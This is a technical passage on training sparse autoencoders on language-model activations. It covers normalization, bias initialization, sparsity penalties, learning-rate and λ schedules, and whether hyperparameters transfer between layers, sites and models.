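"Subtracting the mean" can refer to two different operations. Take two tokens with activations (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1):

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 1) |
| Minus the dataset mean, (5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Minus each token's coordinate mean, 2 | (3, −1, −2) | (3, −2, −1) |

Subtracting the dataset mean, a single vector shared by every token, removes whatever the tokens have in common. OpenAI's preprocessing instead subtracts the mean of each token's own coordinates, which removes only the part of each vector along (1, 1, 1). In this example, that leaves a large shared offset of 3 in the first coordinate. It therefore doesn't replace dataset-mean centring, which prevented the dead latents caused by a large offset.

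In GPT-2, removing the coordinate mean from the residual stream doesn't change the model's output, since every layernorm applied to the stream subtracts that mean anyway. Many newer models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use RMSNorm, which rescales vectors without subtracting their coordinate mean. In those models the coordinate mean can carry information that later layers use.

Centring also affects what a scaling constant does. Suppose a site's mean vector has length 9 and the tokens vary around it by about 1, so the average activation length is about 9.1. Anthropic's rule for 768 dimensions would scale that average to 27.7, leaving the varying part only about 3 long. Subtracting the mean first would make the varying part 27.7 long, and the same λ would act on it about nine times more weakly. Anthropic's published steps don't include centring, so the strength of its λ depends partly on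 the mean vector's length.

### The pre-encoder bias and where it starts

In most of these recipes, the SAE subtracts a learned pre-encoder bias c from the activations. Bricken and colleagues note that this is equivalent to subtracting a fixed vector from all the data before training.

Like Bricken and colleagues, Gao and colleagues start c at the geometric median, which they estimate from a sample. Outliers shift the geometric median less than they shift the mean. For example, if a coordinate is 1 on 63 tokens and 100 on one other, its mean is about 2.5 but its median is 1. The geometric median has no simple formula in many dimensions, but a program can find it by repeatedly averaging the data, giving less weight to points far from the current estimate.

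Bloom listed this starting point among the three changes that helped his GPT-2 SAEs most. He said it seemed to prevent hard-to-interpret latents that fired very often and had made his earlier scores misleadingly good. He also said Anthropic had recommended it from the start, but he hadn't implemented it. In some of his SAEs, the bias ended training closer to the geometric median than to the mean.

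This is weak evidence for the geometric median in particular. Bloom changed several things at once, resampling also helped remove those latents, and he thought starting at the mean might be just as good.

Anthropic's formulas from 2024 and 2025 drop the subtraction before the encoder and keep only the bias after the decoder. This doesn't limit what the SAE can represent, because

E(x − c) + b = Ex + (b − Ec)

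and the encoder bias can take the value b − Ec. Training may still differ. With a pre-encoder bias, a change to one vector corrects the offset for every latent at once. Without it, each latent's encoder bias has to cancel its own share of the offset. Google DeepMind's test, described earlier, found at most a slight loss from removing the pre-encoder bias.

The biases' starting values probably matter more than whether the SAE has a pre-encoder bias. Gemma Scope has one but starts it at zero, so it does no centring at first. An SAE without one could start fully centred if its decoder bias began at the geometric median m and its encoder bias at −Em. Anthropic's 2024 recipe starts both biases at zero. The 2025 recipe sets the encoder biases from data, as described earlier, which already compensates for the offset.

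### Running someone else's SAE

An SAE given inputs on the wrong scale still runs without an error. Suppose a latent has an encoder bias of −3, and the dot product of its encoder vector with some input is 2, so the latent is off. If a user supplies activations four times too large, the dot product becomes 8 and the latent activates with value 5. In a ReLU SAE, this can raise L0 sharply. In a TopK SAE, L0 stays at k, so the mistake is harder to notice even though the wrong latents may be active.

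OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs need four steps for each token:

1. Subtract the token's coordinate mean, and save it.
2. Divide by the vector's length, and save that too.
3. Run the SAE.
4. Multiply the reconstruction by the saved length and add back the saved mean.

The last step matters whenever the reconstruction goes back into the language model. Without it, the vector would have a length of about 1, much smaller than the outputs that later layers add to it.

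Gemma Scope's SAEs take raw activations, because the team built the scaling and the pre-encoder bias into the released weights. If training used sx as its input, the conversion leaves the encoder and decoder matrices unchanged and sets

- encoder bias: (b − Ec)/s
- thresholds: θ/s
- decoder bias: c/s

The latents then fire on the same inputs as before, with activations in the model's original units. Subtracting the decoder bias before encoding would centre the data twice. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) states that it runs the released weights without this subtraction. This conversion isn't possible for OpenAI's SAEs, because each token has its own scale.

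The conversion makes further training harder. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes having to undo it without knowing the original constant. That work reused Gemma Scope's λ and bandwidth, which are right only for activations on the scale used in the original training. A user can estimate the constant from raw activations, but the estimate depends on which text and tokens are used. If the rescaled activations come out twice as long as they should, the L0 penalty is four times too weak.

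Users also need to know which tokens the SAE trained on. The developers of Qwen Scope, a 2026 set of SAEs for Qwen models, left out extremely long activations but didn't state their cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. For one SAE at layer 7, each cutoff removed the same 0.8% of tokens, and removing them lowered the normalized MSE from 1.02, which is worse than always predicting the mean, to 0.24. At layer 30, a cutoff of 10 removed 0.8% of tokens and a cutoff of 20 removed none, so users need to know which cutoff was used there.

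The software that extracts the activations can also change them. TransformerLens, a common library for this, can adjust a model's weights so that the coordinates of each residual stream vector average to zero. This leaves GPT-2's predictions unchanged, but an SAE trained on unadjusted activations then gets different inputs from those it was trained on. According to the SAELens guide, it is often best to turn this option off.

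SAELens saves an SAE's training settings in cfg.json, which is the first place to look for the normalization setting. For other SAEs, a user can run ordinary text through the SAE and compare L0 and normalized MSE with the published values. A large mismatch in either is a reason to check the scaling, centring and excluded tokens before interpreting any latents.

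## Sparsity penalties and learning-rate schedules

Scaling the activations makes values of λ easier to compare, but researchers still have to pick one. Most teams train several SAEs with different values and choose among them afterwards. They also have to decide how λ and the learning rate should change during training, but there is much less published evidence on these schedules than on the penalties.

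### Choosing λ

Choosing the sparsity coefficient λ by lowest training loss doesn't work. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of activations, so for any fixed SAE it rises with λ. The lowest loss that training could reach therefore rises too, and a ranking by loss would always favour the smallest λ.

Anthropic warned in April 2024 that losses at different λ are not comparable, and published results that illustrate the problem. The table covers three SAEs trained on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, each with 131,072 latents. The last three columns show each SAE's loss recalculated at all three values of λ, assuming that the baseline's error is 512 before the MSE is normalized.

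| λ in training | L0 | Loss recovered | Loss at λ = 2 | Loss at λ = 5 | Loss at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 98.3% | 50 | 102 | 188 |
| 5 | 39 | 96.4% | 57 | 92 | 150 |
| 10 | 20 | 91.4% | 81 | 103 | 138 |

Of the three SAEs, the one trained with λ = 2 looks best because its own training loss is the lowest (50, compared with 92 and 138). Scoring all three with the same λ doesn't settle which is best, because the SAE trained with that λ always scores best. Anthropic chose the λ that gave the most useful latents for later analysis.

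These figures also help resolve the 2023 ambiguity over whether the squared error was summed or averaged. Each SAE has the best loss at its own λ only if the baseline error is between about 340 and 690. That fits a squared error summed over 512 coordinates, whereas averaging would put the baseline near 1. Anthropic's default λ of 5 was therefore almost certainly used with a summed error. Conmy averaged the error and used λ from 0.008 to 0.016. With 2,048 neurons, those values correspond to about 16 to 33 for a summed error, before any adjustment for the scale of the activations.

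Many researchers aim for a range of L0 instead. *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) cites a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models. Bloom replied that this was open to debate, since the true L0 could be very high. L0 can also be an unstable target. Anthropic saw cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

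The λ that gives the desired L0 may not give the best decoder vectors. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind tested this by replacing the encoders of trained SAEs with a search algorithm that chose the active latents and their strengths, which let him compare decoders at any L0. On a one-layer model, the decoder from an SAE trained at an L0 of 99 recovered the most loss, even when the search could use far fewer latents. A second test, which used the original encoder but kept only its strongest activations, supported the same conclusion. Smith suggested training with a weaker penalty than seems ideal and reducing L0 afterwards.

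This advice is based on loss recovered and a manual look at a few latents. This evidence doesn't rule out the problem Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe, in which an SAE whose L0 is too high mixes features together.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

As shown earlier, when a latent works alone on a feature of strength a, the L1 loss is lowest at an activation of a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the best activation is zero and the SAE misses the feature entirely. The table shows the best activation when λ is 1, and compares it with a penalty on L0 and with TopK:

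| Feature strength | L1 penalty | L0 penalty | TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

The L1 penalty lowers every active latent by the same amount, 0.5, so weak features lose the largest share of their activation. An L0 penalty adds a fixed λ to the loss for each active latent, however strongly it fires. A latent should therefore fire if a² is greater than λ, and firing below full strength would not reduce the penalty.

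Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in whole SAEs with the ratio

average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂·x

A ratio below 1 means that making every reconstruction longer would reduce the error. Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would be misleading, because an SAE that misses part of the input gives a shorter output even without shrinkage. For example, if the input is (1, 1), a reconstruction of (1, 0) has a ratio of 1, while (0.5, 0) has a ratio of 0.5. On the neurons of a one-layer model, standard SAEs had ratios below 1, which fell as λ increased.

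### Fine-tuning and gated SAEs

To correct the shrinkage, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey proposed in early 2024 to train with the L1 penalty and then fine-tune some of the SAE's parameters without it. Fine-tuning all of them would let the SAE lose its sparsity. Multiplying every activation by the same factor wouldn't correct the values in the table above, because the factor that raises 1 to 1.5 would also raise 3.5 to 5.25 instead of 4. Adding 0.5 to every active latent would correct them exactly.

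Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested such a repair by freezing a standard SAE and training only a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the standard SAE and their own design, the gated SAE. Because the frozen SAE kept its encoder and decoder directions, the rest of the gap had to come from those directions. The L1 penalty therefore seems to harm the directions an SAE learns as well as how strongly its latents fire, which fits Smith's finding that decoders trained with weaker penalties were better.

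A gated SAE applies the penalty only to the decision about whether a latent is active. For latent i it computes two values from the same encoder vector:

- gate: πᵢ = eᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ
- strength: ReLU(exp(rᵢ) eᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ′)

The latent outputs its strength if the gate is positive, and zero otherwise. The scale rᵢ and the second bias bᵢ′ let the strength differ from the gate. In the one-latent example, the gate could shrink to 1 while the strength stayed at 1.5.

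An on-off decision has no useful gradient, so the loss needs three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction that uses the positive gate values as activations. The loss term containing it trains the gates to detect useful features. The code holds the decoder constant in this term so that shrunken gate values don't distort the decoder vectors. Letting the term update the decoder made results worse in an ablation on a one-layer model.

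Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage, and at many sites they needed about half the L0 of standard SAEs to recover the same share of the loss. A gated training step takes up to 50% more compute, so the standard SAEs had 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that standard SAEs also have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 without helping much, and that a simple way of pruning them might reduce the gap.

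The evidence on interpretability is less clear. Raters who mostly didn't know which SAE a latent came from judged 342 latents as uninterpretable (0), possibly interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Latents from Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

JumpReLU SAEs reach a similar result but still need a λ for their L0 penalty, and λ values mean something different there. TopK removes λ, but researchers must still choose L0.

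### The tanh penalty

Anthropic tried another remedy for shrinkage, which it described in February 2024. It replaced the L1 penalty on an activation f with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

This penalty has a slope of A near zero, where it acts like an L1 penalty with λ = A. It levels off at A/B for large f, so shrinking a strongly active latent barely reduces the penalty. With A and B both at 1, the features of strength 1.5 and 4 in the earlier table would give activations of about 1.39 and 4.00.

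SAEs trained this way recovered more of the loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A, B and parts of the architecture didn't fix the problem.

One theory was that the L1 penalty helps because it is larger for strong activations, which discourages latents from firing often and strongly. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a large enough tanh penalty would also remove the frequent latents, but it didn't. Anthropic set the tanh penalty aside, even though the trade-off curve alone would have favored adopting it.

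In January 2025 a tanh penalty reappeared in Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU SAEs:

λ Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

The recipe gives values of λ "around 10" in one place and a default of 20 in another. A linear increase from 0 to 20 averages 10 over the run, so both numbers could describe the same setting, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. At λ = 20 and with a decoder vector of length 1, the penalty is about 20 whether a latent fires at 1 or at 5, which is close to an L0 penalty. Under the same scaling of the activations, the April 2024 default of λ = 5 would make a lone latent fire 2.5 below its true strength.

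Anthropic doesn't say whether the frequent latents went away, or why the penalty was worth using again. The new recipe also had learned thresholds and a much slower rise in λ, and either could be the reason. Frequent latents still concerned the interpretability company Goodfire, which says in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* that it avoided TopK and JumpReLU because they seemed to produce some of them. Goodfire kept the L1 penalty and Anthropic's April 2024 settings, and tuned only λ.

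The January recipe came without benchmarks or sample code. An outside test, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, found that the recipe reached the correct L0 on a toy model and beat BatchTopK at high L0 on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a known property. These results support the recipe as a whole but don't show how much the tanh penalty contributed.

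### The schedules side by side

| | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, April 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | L1 | L1, weighted by decoder length | L0 | tanh |
| Learning rate | Value not given | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.0002 |
| Change in learning rate | None adopted | Falls to zero over the last 20% | Rises over the first 1,000 steps | Falls to zero over the last 20% |
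| Default λ | Varies by run | 5 | Varies by run | "Around 10", or 20 |
| Change in λ | None described | Rises from 0 over the first 5% | Rises from 0 over the first 10,000 steps | Rises from 0 over the whole run |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Adam's beta1 | Not given | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Anthropic's April recipe trained for 200,000 steps by default, and the sparsity coefficient λ reached its full value after the first 10,000. Lieberum and colleagues also increased λ over 10,000 steps. Templeton and colleagues applied the April recipe to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

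None of the recipes in the table came with a test that changed only the λ schedule or only the learning-rate decay.

### Why λ starts at zero

Raising λ slowly gives latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty is strong enough to drive their activations to zero. As shown earlier, a training step pushes up the activation of a latent with a unit-length decoder vector only if 2dᵢ·(x − x̂) exceeds λ. Under Anthropic's scaling, when the reconstruction is still close to zero, the left side typically has a magnitude of about 2 for a random decoder vector.

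If λ were 5 from the first step, only about 1% of the latents that fire on an input would be pushed upwards, compared with about 62% if λ were 1 and all of them if λ were 0. In the April recipe, λ is still only 1 at step 2,000, and by then many decoder vectors have had time to turn towards useful directions.

Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 baselines used the same 5% rise and had few dead latents, which fits this explanation. But those SAEs also had the length-weighted penalty, so they don't show what the rise in λ did by itself.

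The tanh penalty is another reason to raise λ slowly, because it is steepest for weak activations. Suppose a latent fires at 0.2 on a feature of strength 10, and ignore its threshold. The reconstruction error pushes the activation up with a force of 19.6. At λ = 20, the penalty pushes it down with a force of about 45, so the latent shuts off, even though firing at 10 would give a far lower loss. At λ = 1, the downward force is only about 2, so the latent grows. Once it fires at 2 or more, the penalty hardly affects its strength, even at λ = 20. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for raising λ over the whole run.

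Raising λ throughout the run also has drawbacks. An SAE saved halfway through has trained with at most half the final λ, so its L0 is a poor guide to that of the finished SAE. In the January recipe, the learning rate falls while λ rises from 16 to 20, which leaves the SAE less and less able to adjust to the stronger penalty. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also raises λ throughout, while the learning rate warms up for 500 steps and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. Its training code sweeps λ and the learning rate together for each setting, which is safer than copying either value.

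For designs that set the number of active units directly, lowering that number gradually has a similar purpose. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reaches its target sparsity halfway through training and freezes the choice of active entries for the last 20%.

### Warming up and lowering the learning rate

Warm-up stabilizes the start of training, when the weights are random and Adam's estimates of gradient size are based on too few gradients to be reliable. Bloom's post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, lists it among his three most useful methods, but the clearest evidence for it is Conmy's comparison of warm-up after resampling.

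Lowering the learning rate at the end of training lets each weight settle near its best value. Adam's steps stay roughly the size of the learning rate even when a weight is already close to that value, so without the decrease the weight keeps moving back and forth around it.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found no gain from annealing, which means gradually lowering the learning rate during training. Using a lower rate throughout did help, given enough steps, and it also increased the number of latents that looked like real features in histograms of firing rates. Annealing may have added nothing because a low rate already limits the back-and-forth movement that annealing reduces, and a million steps gave the model enough time to train well at that rate. Shorter training may also explain why annealing became worthwhile in April 2024, when the default run was a fifth as long. Anthropic hasn't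 explained the change.

Other groups differ on whether to decay the learning rate. According to Stevens, OpenAI used no decay, and the bilinear autoencoders were also trained at a constant rate. The SAELens example follows Anthropic and decays the rate over the last 20% of steps.

Anthropic raised its learning rate fourfold between April 2024 and January 2025, which is compatible with the 2023 advice to keep it low because the batch also became 8 to 16 times larger. Larger batches make each gradient less noisy. A common rule of thumb for Adam is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which here would mean a factor of 2.8 to 4.

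### Beta1, pruning and the recommendations that lasted a month

In February 2024, Anthropic also published a list of smaller changes that had improved its SAEs. These included setting Adam's beta1 to zero, allowing decoder vectors to be shorter than 1, removing the pre-encoder bias, and pruning, which generally means removing parts of a network that contribute little. In its March update, Anthropic listed the beta1 change, pruning, and ghost gradients among the changes that no longer gave meaningful improvements.

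Beta1 controls how quickly past gradients fade from Adam's running average m. At the usual 0.9, m mostly reflects roughly the last ten steps. At 0, Adam uses only the current gradient. It is not obvious why 0 should be better. It stops the weights of rarely firing latents from moving after those latents go silent, but the total movement from a single firing after a long gap is almost the same at either setting, about 32 times the learning rate. Setting beta1 to 0 makes this movement happen in one step instead of spreading it over dozens.

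Apart from removing the pre-encoder bias, discussed earlier, Google DeepMind tested two of the February changes separately:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| beta1 at 0 | Usually a better trade-off curve, never a worse one |
| Decoder vectors of length 1 or less | No effect on the trade-off curve |

The second change was meant to help identify useless latents. The L1 penalty pushes the decoder vectors of useful latents to the maximum length, but not those of useless ones. With a little weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), the lengths did split into two groups, one near 1 and one lower. The groups roughly matched other measures of how much each latent contributed.

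The test of beta1 is the best controlled evidence for any optimizer setting here, but the write-up gives the default as 0.99, whereas Adam's usual default, and the value in Anthropic's April recipe, is 0.9. If the team really used 0.99, it compared no averaging of gradients with averaging over about a hundred steps, and the result might not hold against 0.9.

Google DeepMind made beta1 = 0 its default and adopted none of the other February recommendations. It knew by then that Anthropic no longer saw a difference, but reasoned that the setting sometimes helped and hadn't done any harm. Gemma Scope still used it in August 2024, four months after Anthropic had published a recipe that set beta1 to 0.9.

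## Whether settings carry over between layers, sites and models

Tuning every SAE separately takes a lot of compute when a release contains hundreds of them, so researchers usually reuse settings that worked elsewhere. Learning rates seem to carry over fairly well between layers of the same model, but not between SAEs of very different widths. The sparsity coefficient λ carries over only roughly, even after scaling. Starting thresholds that work at one site can fail badly at another.

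### One λ for twelve layers

Bloom trained 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small without scaling, using the same number of latents, a λ of 0.00008 and a learning rate of 0.0004 for all of them. The model's own prediction loss was about 3.3.

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Live latents | Prediction loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 80% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 15 | 98.4% | 83% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 19 | 98.1% | 80% | 3.37 |
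| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 86% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33 | 95.8% | 98% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 44 | 94.9% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 50 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65 | 92.6% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 54 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

L0 rose almost sixfold between layer 0 and layer 9 although λ stayed the same. A likely reason, which Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom, is that activation vectors get longer from layer to layer, so the same λ encouraged sparsity less strongly in later layers. This explanation also fits the dead latents, which were most common in the early layers, where the penalty was strongest.

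Activation length can't be the whole explanation, though. A weaker penalty should improve reconstruction, but Bloom noticed that the explained variance fell. L0 also dropped after layer 9. Later layers are probably harder to reconstruct at any given L0, perhaps because each token contains more features there. Gao and colleagues found evidence for this in the same model. They rescaled every vector to length 1 and fixed the number of active latents, and normalized MSE still rose through the residual stream until near the end. Raising λ in step with activation length would remove the effect Lang described, but the layers would still differ in how well an SAE of a given L0 can reconstruct them.

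### What scaling achieves

Anthropic intended its √n scaling to make λ comparable between models. Its April 2024 results for three sites show how well this works. All the SAEs had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps.

| Site | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 | Normalized MSE at λ = 5 | Loss recovered at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 100 | 39 | 20 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
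| Four-layer model, MLP | 264 | 70 | 26 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82 | 33 | 9 | 0.163 | 90.4% |

At λ = 5, L0 differs by about a factor of two between sites. The gap changes with λ, as the four-layer model's MLP has 2.7 times as many active latents as the one-layer model's at λ = 2, but only 1.3 times as many at λ = 10. By interpolation, reaching an L0 of 33 would take a λ of about 6 for the one-layer MLP, 8.5 for the four-layer MLP and 5 for the residual stream. These values are close, given that raw activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude.

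Scaling puts λ in common units, so a value from one site is a sensible starting point at another. It can't equalize sparsity, because vectors of the same length can contain different numbers of features. Suppose the vectors at two sites all have length 10, but each vector at the first site contains 4 orthogonal features of strength 5, while each at the second contains 25 orthogonal features of strength 2. When λ is 5, a lone latent stays off for any feature weaker than 2.5, so the best SAE for the first site has an L0 of 4 and the best one for the second has an L0 of 0.

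Under the √n convention, the same λ also lets through relatively weaker features in a wider model. A feature of strength 2.5 makes up about 1.2% of a typical vector's squared length in a model with 512 dimensions, but only 0.15% in one with 4,096. This is reasonable if wider models represent more features per token. Gemma Scope's convention sets the average squared length to 1, so a given λ puts the cut-off at the same share of squared length at any width. Anthropic's results don't list the activation widths, so we can't tell from them which convention carries over better.

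### Recent attempts to share settings

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, reused settings more widely than most. They trained SAEs on several language models and two image generators with the same learning rate and, for the designs that need a λ, the same λ of 5. They didn't tune these values for each model or layer.

They could do this only after rescaling the activations, and the right method depended on the site. On raw activations from Gemma 2 2B, training was stable in early layers and increasingly unstable in deeper ones. Dividing by a single standard deviation fixed this for the Gemma models, where the team took activations just after a normalization step. At sites without such a step, that wasn't enough, and the team had to divide each vector by its own root mean square.

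Training then worked everywhere, but the quality of the SAEs varied. ReLU SAEs explained 87% of the variance on one set of Gemma activations and 64% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team also scored how distinguishable each SAE's latents are, based on L0 and the overlap between decoder vectors. JumpReLU SAEs scored between 64 and 98 out of 100, depending on the model and data, while a new design whose latents can also take negative values stayed above 98. The team didn't search for the best λ at each site, so we can't tell how much a better value would have helped the weaker SAEs. Training did adapt to each site in one respect, because the team used each run's loss curves to decide when to stop it.

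*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) follows Anthropic's scaled recipe on two models that control robots. In one of them, a single λ gave very different sparsity at different layers even after scaling, so the paper chooses λ separately for each layer to get an L0 of about 80.

Unusual activations can require a λ far outside the normal range. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trains SAEs on the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, with a target L0 of 20 to 50. Before normalization, a λ of 0.1 gave an L0 of 2,957, and a λ of 5 (with a different learning rate) gave 14. After normalization, a λ of 0.15 gave 31. L0 still did not fall steadily as λ rose. It was 43 at a λ of 0.08 and 53 at 0.12, so either the results were noisy or something else changed between runs.

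New penalties add coefficients that may need their own tuning. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with an extra penalty that makes each output latent depend on few input latents. The paper suggests that the settings may need tuning for each layer. *SCALAR* (2025) tested this design on four layers of a toy model and found that the best coefficient varied between layers. SAEs trained with the extra penalty beat ordinary TopK SAEs at only two of the four layers.

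### Targeting L0 instead of choosing λ

Training code can also adjust the penalty until L0 reaches a chosen value. *SynthSAEBench* does this by multiplying λ by a factor that rises when L0 is above its target and falls when it is below. The adjustment also accounts for how fast L0 is changing, to avoid overshooting. This lets the benchmark compare designs at the same L0.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, build the target into the loss. For a target of L*, the loss is

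loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(2/L*)(L0 − L*)²

Suppose that at the end of training, one more active latent per input would reduce the squared error by v. Setting the benefit equal to the added penalty gives

L0 = L*(1 + v/(4λ))

If v is 0.4λ at one site and 0.8λ at another, L0 settles 10% above its target at the first and 20% above at the second. Differences between sites therefore affect L0 much less than with an ordinary penalty. But a λ tuned for the ordinary L0 penalty won't give the new penalty the same strength. The paper describes the two penalties as pushing about equally hard when L0 is twice its target, whereas under the printed formula the new one pushes four times as hard.

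With scaled activations and this penalty, McDougall and colleagues used the same learning rate, JumpReLU bandwidth and range of target L0 values (10 to 150) for every Gemma 3 model size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The best L0 target may differ between sites. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average similarity between decoder vectors, which rises when latents mix features. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200, twice the upper end of the usual rule of thumb, also did best at predicting known properties from a few latents.

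Anthropic's January 2025 method reached the correct L0 on a toy model over a wide range of λ. If large models behaved this way, a roughly correct λ would be good enough, and a fixed L0 target could force L0 away from the value training would otherwise find. The evidence from Gemma is less clear, because the similarity between decoder vectors changes little over a wide range of L0.

### Learning rates for wider SAEs

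The best learning rate depends much more on an SAE's width than on its site. Gao and colleagues found that it stayed within a factor of two across the layers and sites of GPT-2 small. When they increased the number of latents, the largest learning rate that still converged fell in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Going from 32,000 latents to 16 million, a 500-fold increase, would therefore lower the limit by a factor of about 22, for example from 0.001 to about 0.000045.

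Gao and colleagues don't explain the square root, but a plausible reason is that each latent in a larger SAE fires on fewer tokens per batch. With batches of 131,072 tokens and 32 active latents per token, an average latent fires on about 131 tokens per batch in the smaller SAE and about once every four batches in the larger one. Each latent in the larger SAE therefore gets a batch that is effectively 500 times smaller. The rule of thumb that Adam's learning rate should scale with the square root of the batch size gives the same factor of 22.

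The best learning rate also depends on when training stops. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for training to convergence (until the error stops falling) was about four times smaller than the best rate for getting the lowest error from a fixed amount of compute. They kept the rate constant during each run, so a rate high enough for fast early progress would keep the weights from settling later. Someone who tunes the rate on short runs with 32,000 latents and then trains 16 million latents to convergence might need to lower it about 90-fold.

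Wider autoencoders also need more training tokens. The number needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. At those rates, 500 times as many latents would need about 42 to 57 times as many tokens.

These rules are less certain at large widths. The learning-rate sweep that Gao and colleagues plot stops at 65,536 latents, and they describe their fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4. They didn't have the compute to train their SAE with 16 million latents to convergence. On GPT-4, but not on GPT-2 small, they capped the size of the gradient to stop training from diverging at higher learning rates.

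*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a similar trend, with the best learning rate falling roughly as a power law as compute increased. Anthropic extrapolated this trend to choose learning rates for its larger runs. More compute meant both more latents and more training steps, so the trend doesn't separate their effects.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) separates the effects of model width and run length, but in language models rather than sparse autoencoders. It uses μP, a method that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates of different layers so that one peak learning rate works across model widths. Longer runs still needed a lower peak rate.

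Gemma Scope 2 uses a learning rate of 0.00007 for SAEs with anywhere from 16,000 to a million latents. Using one rate for all these widths is compatible with the square-root rule, because the rule sets an upper limit. It would allow a rate eight times higher for the narrowest SAEs, but a rate low enough for the widest SAE should also work for narrower ones, though perhaps more slowly.

### A collapse at one site of SmolLM3-3B

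In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) extended gated SAEs so that one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. A latent is off when its gate value lies between two learned thresholds, positive above the upper one and negative below the lower one. They trained these SAEs on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream at a middle layer of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B.

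SAEs with 32,768 latents trained normally at five of the six sites, but many collapsed at the sixth, SmolLM3-3B's residual stream. The table shows the fraction of variance explained by SAEs from three random seeds. A negative value means the SAE did worse than always predicting the mean.

| λ | Average L0 | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00015 | 756 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
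| 0.00024 | 274 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.00038 | 111 | 0.795 | −0.081 | 0.840 |
| 0.00060 | 72 | −0.520 | 0.833 | −0.189 |
| 0.00096 | 49 | 0.937 | −0.460 | −0.721 |
| 0.00153 | 37 | −1.20 | 0.454 | 0.807 |
| 0.00244 | 27 | −0.436 | −4.26 | 0.447 |
| 0.00389 | 30 | 0.359 | 0.814 | −2.20 |

A small test could have missed the problem. The two lowest values of λ worked for every seed, and testing only seed 0 at λ = 0.00096 would have given a score of 0.937.

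SAEs with half as many latents didn't collapse at this site, which made width look like the cause. But the two sets of runs also differed in other ways, as an appendix now explains. The submitted paper had left out the starting thresholds, which the team had tuned for each model and site:

| Model | MLP output | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
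| SmolLM3-3B | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.5 at full width, 0.001 at half width |

On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, the half-width SAEs started with thresholds 500 times smaller than those of the full-width SAEs. They were also the only reported SAEs for which the code reset thresholds whenever it gave dead latents new weights.

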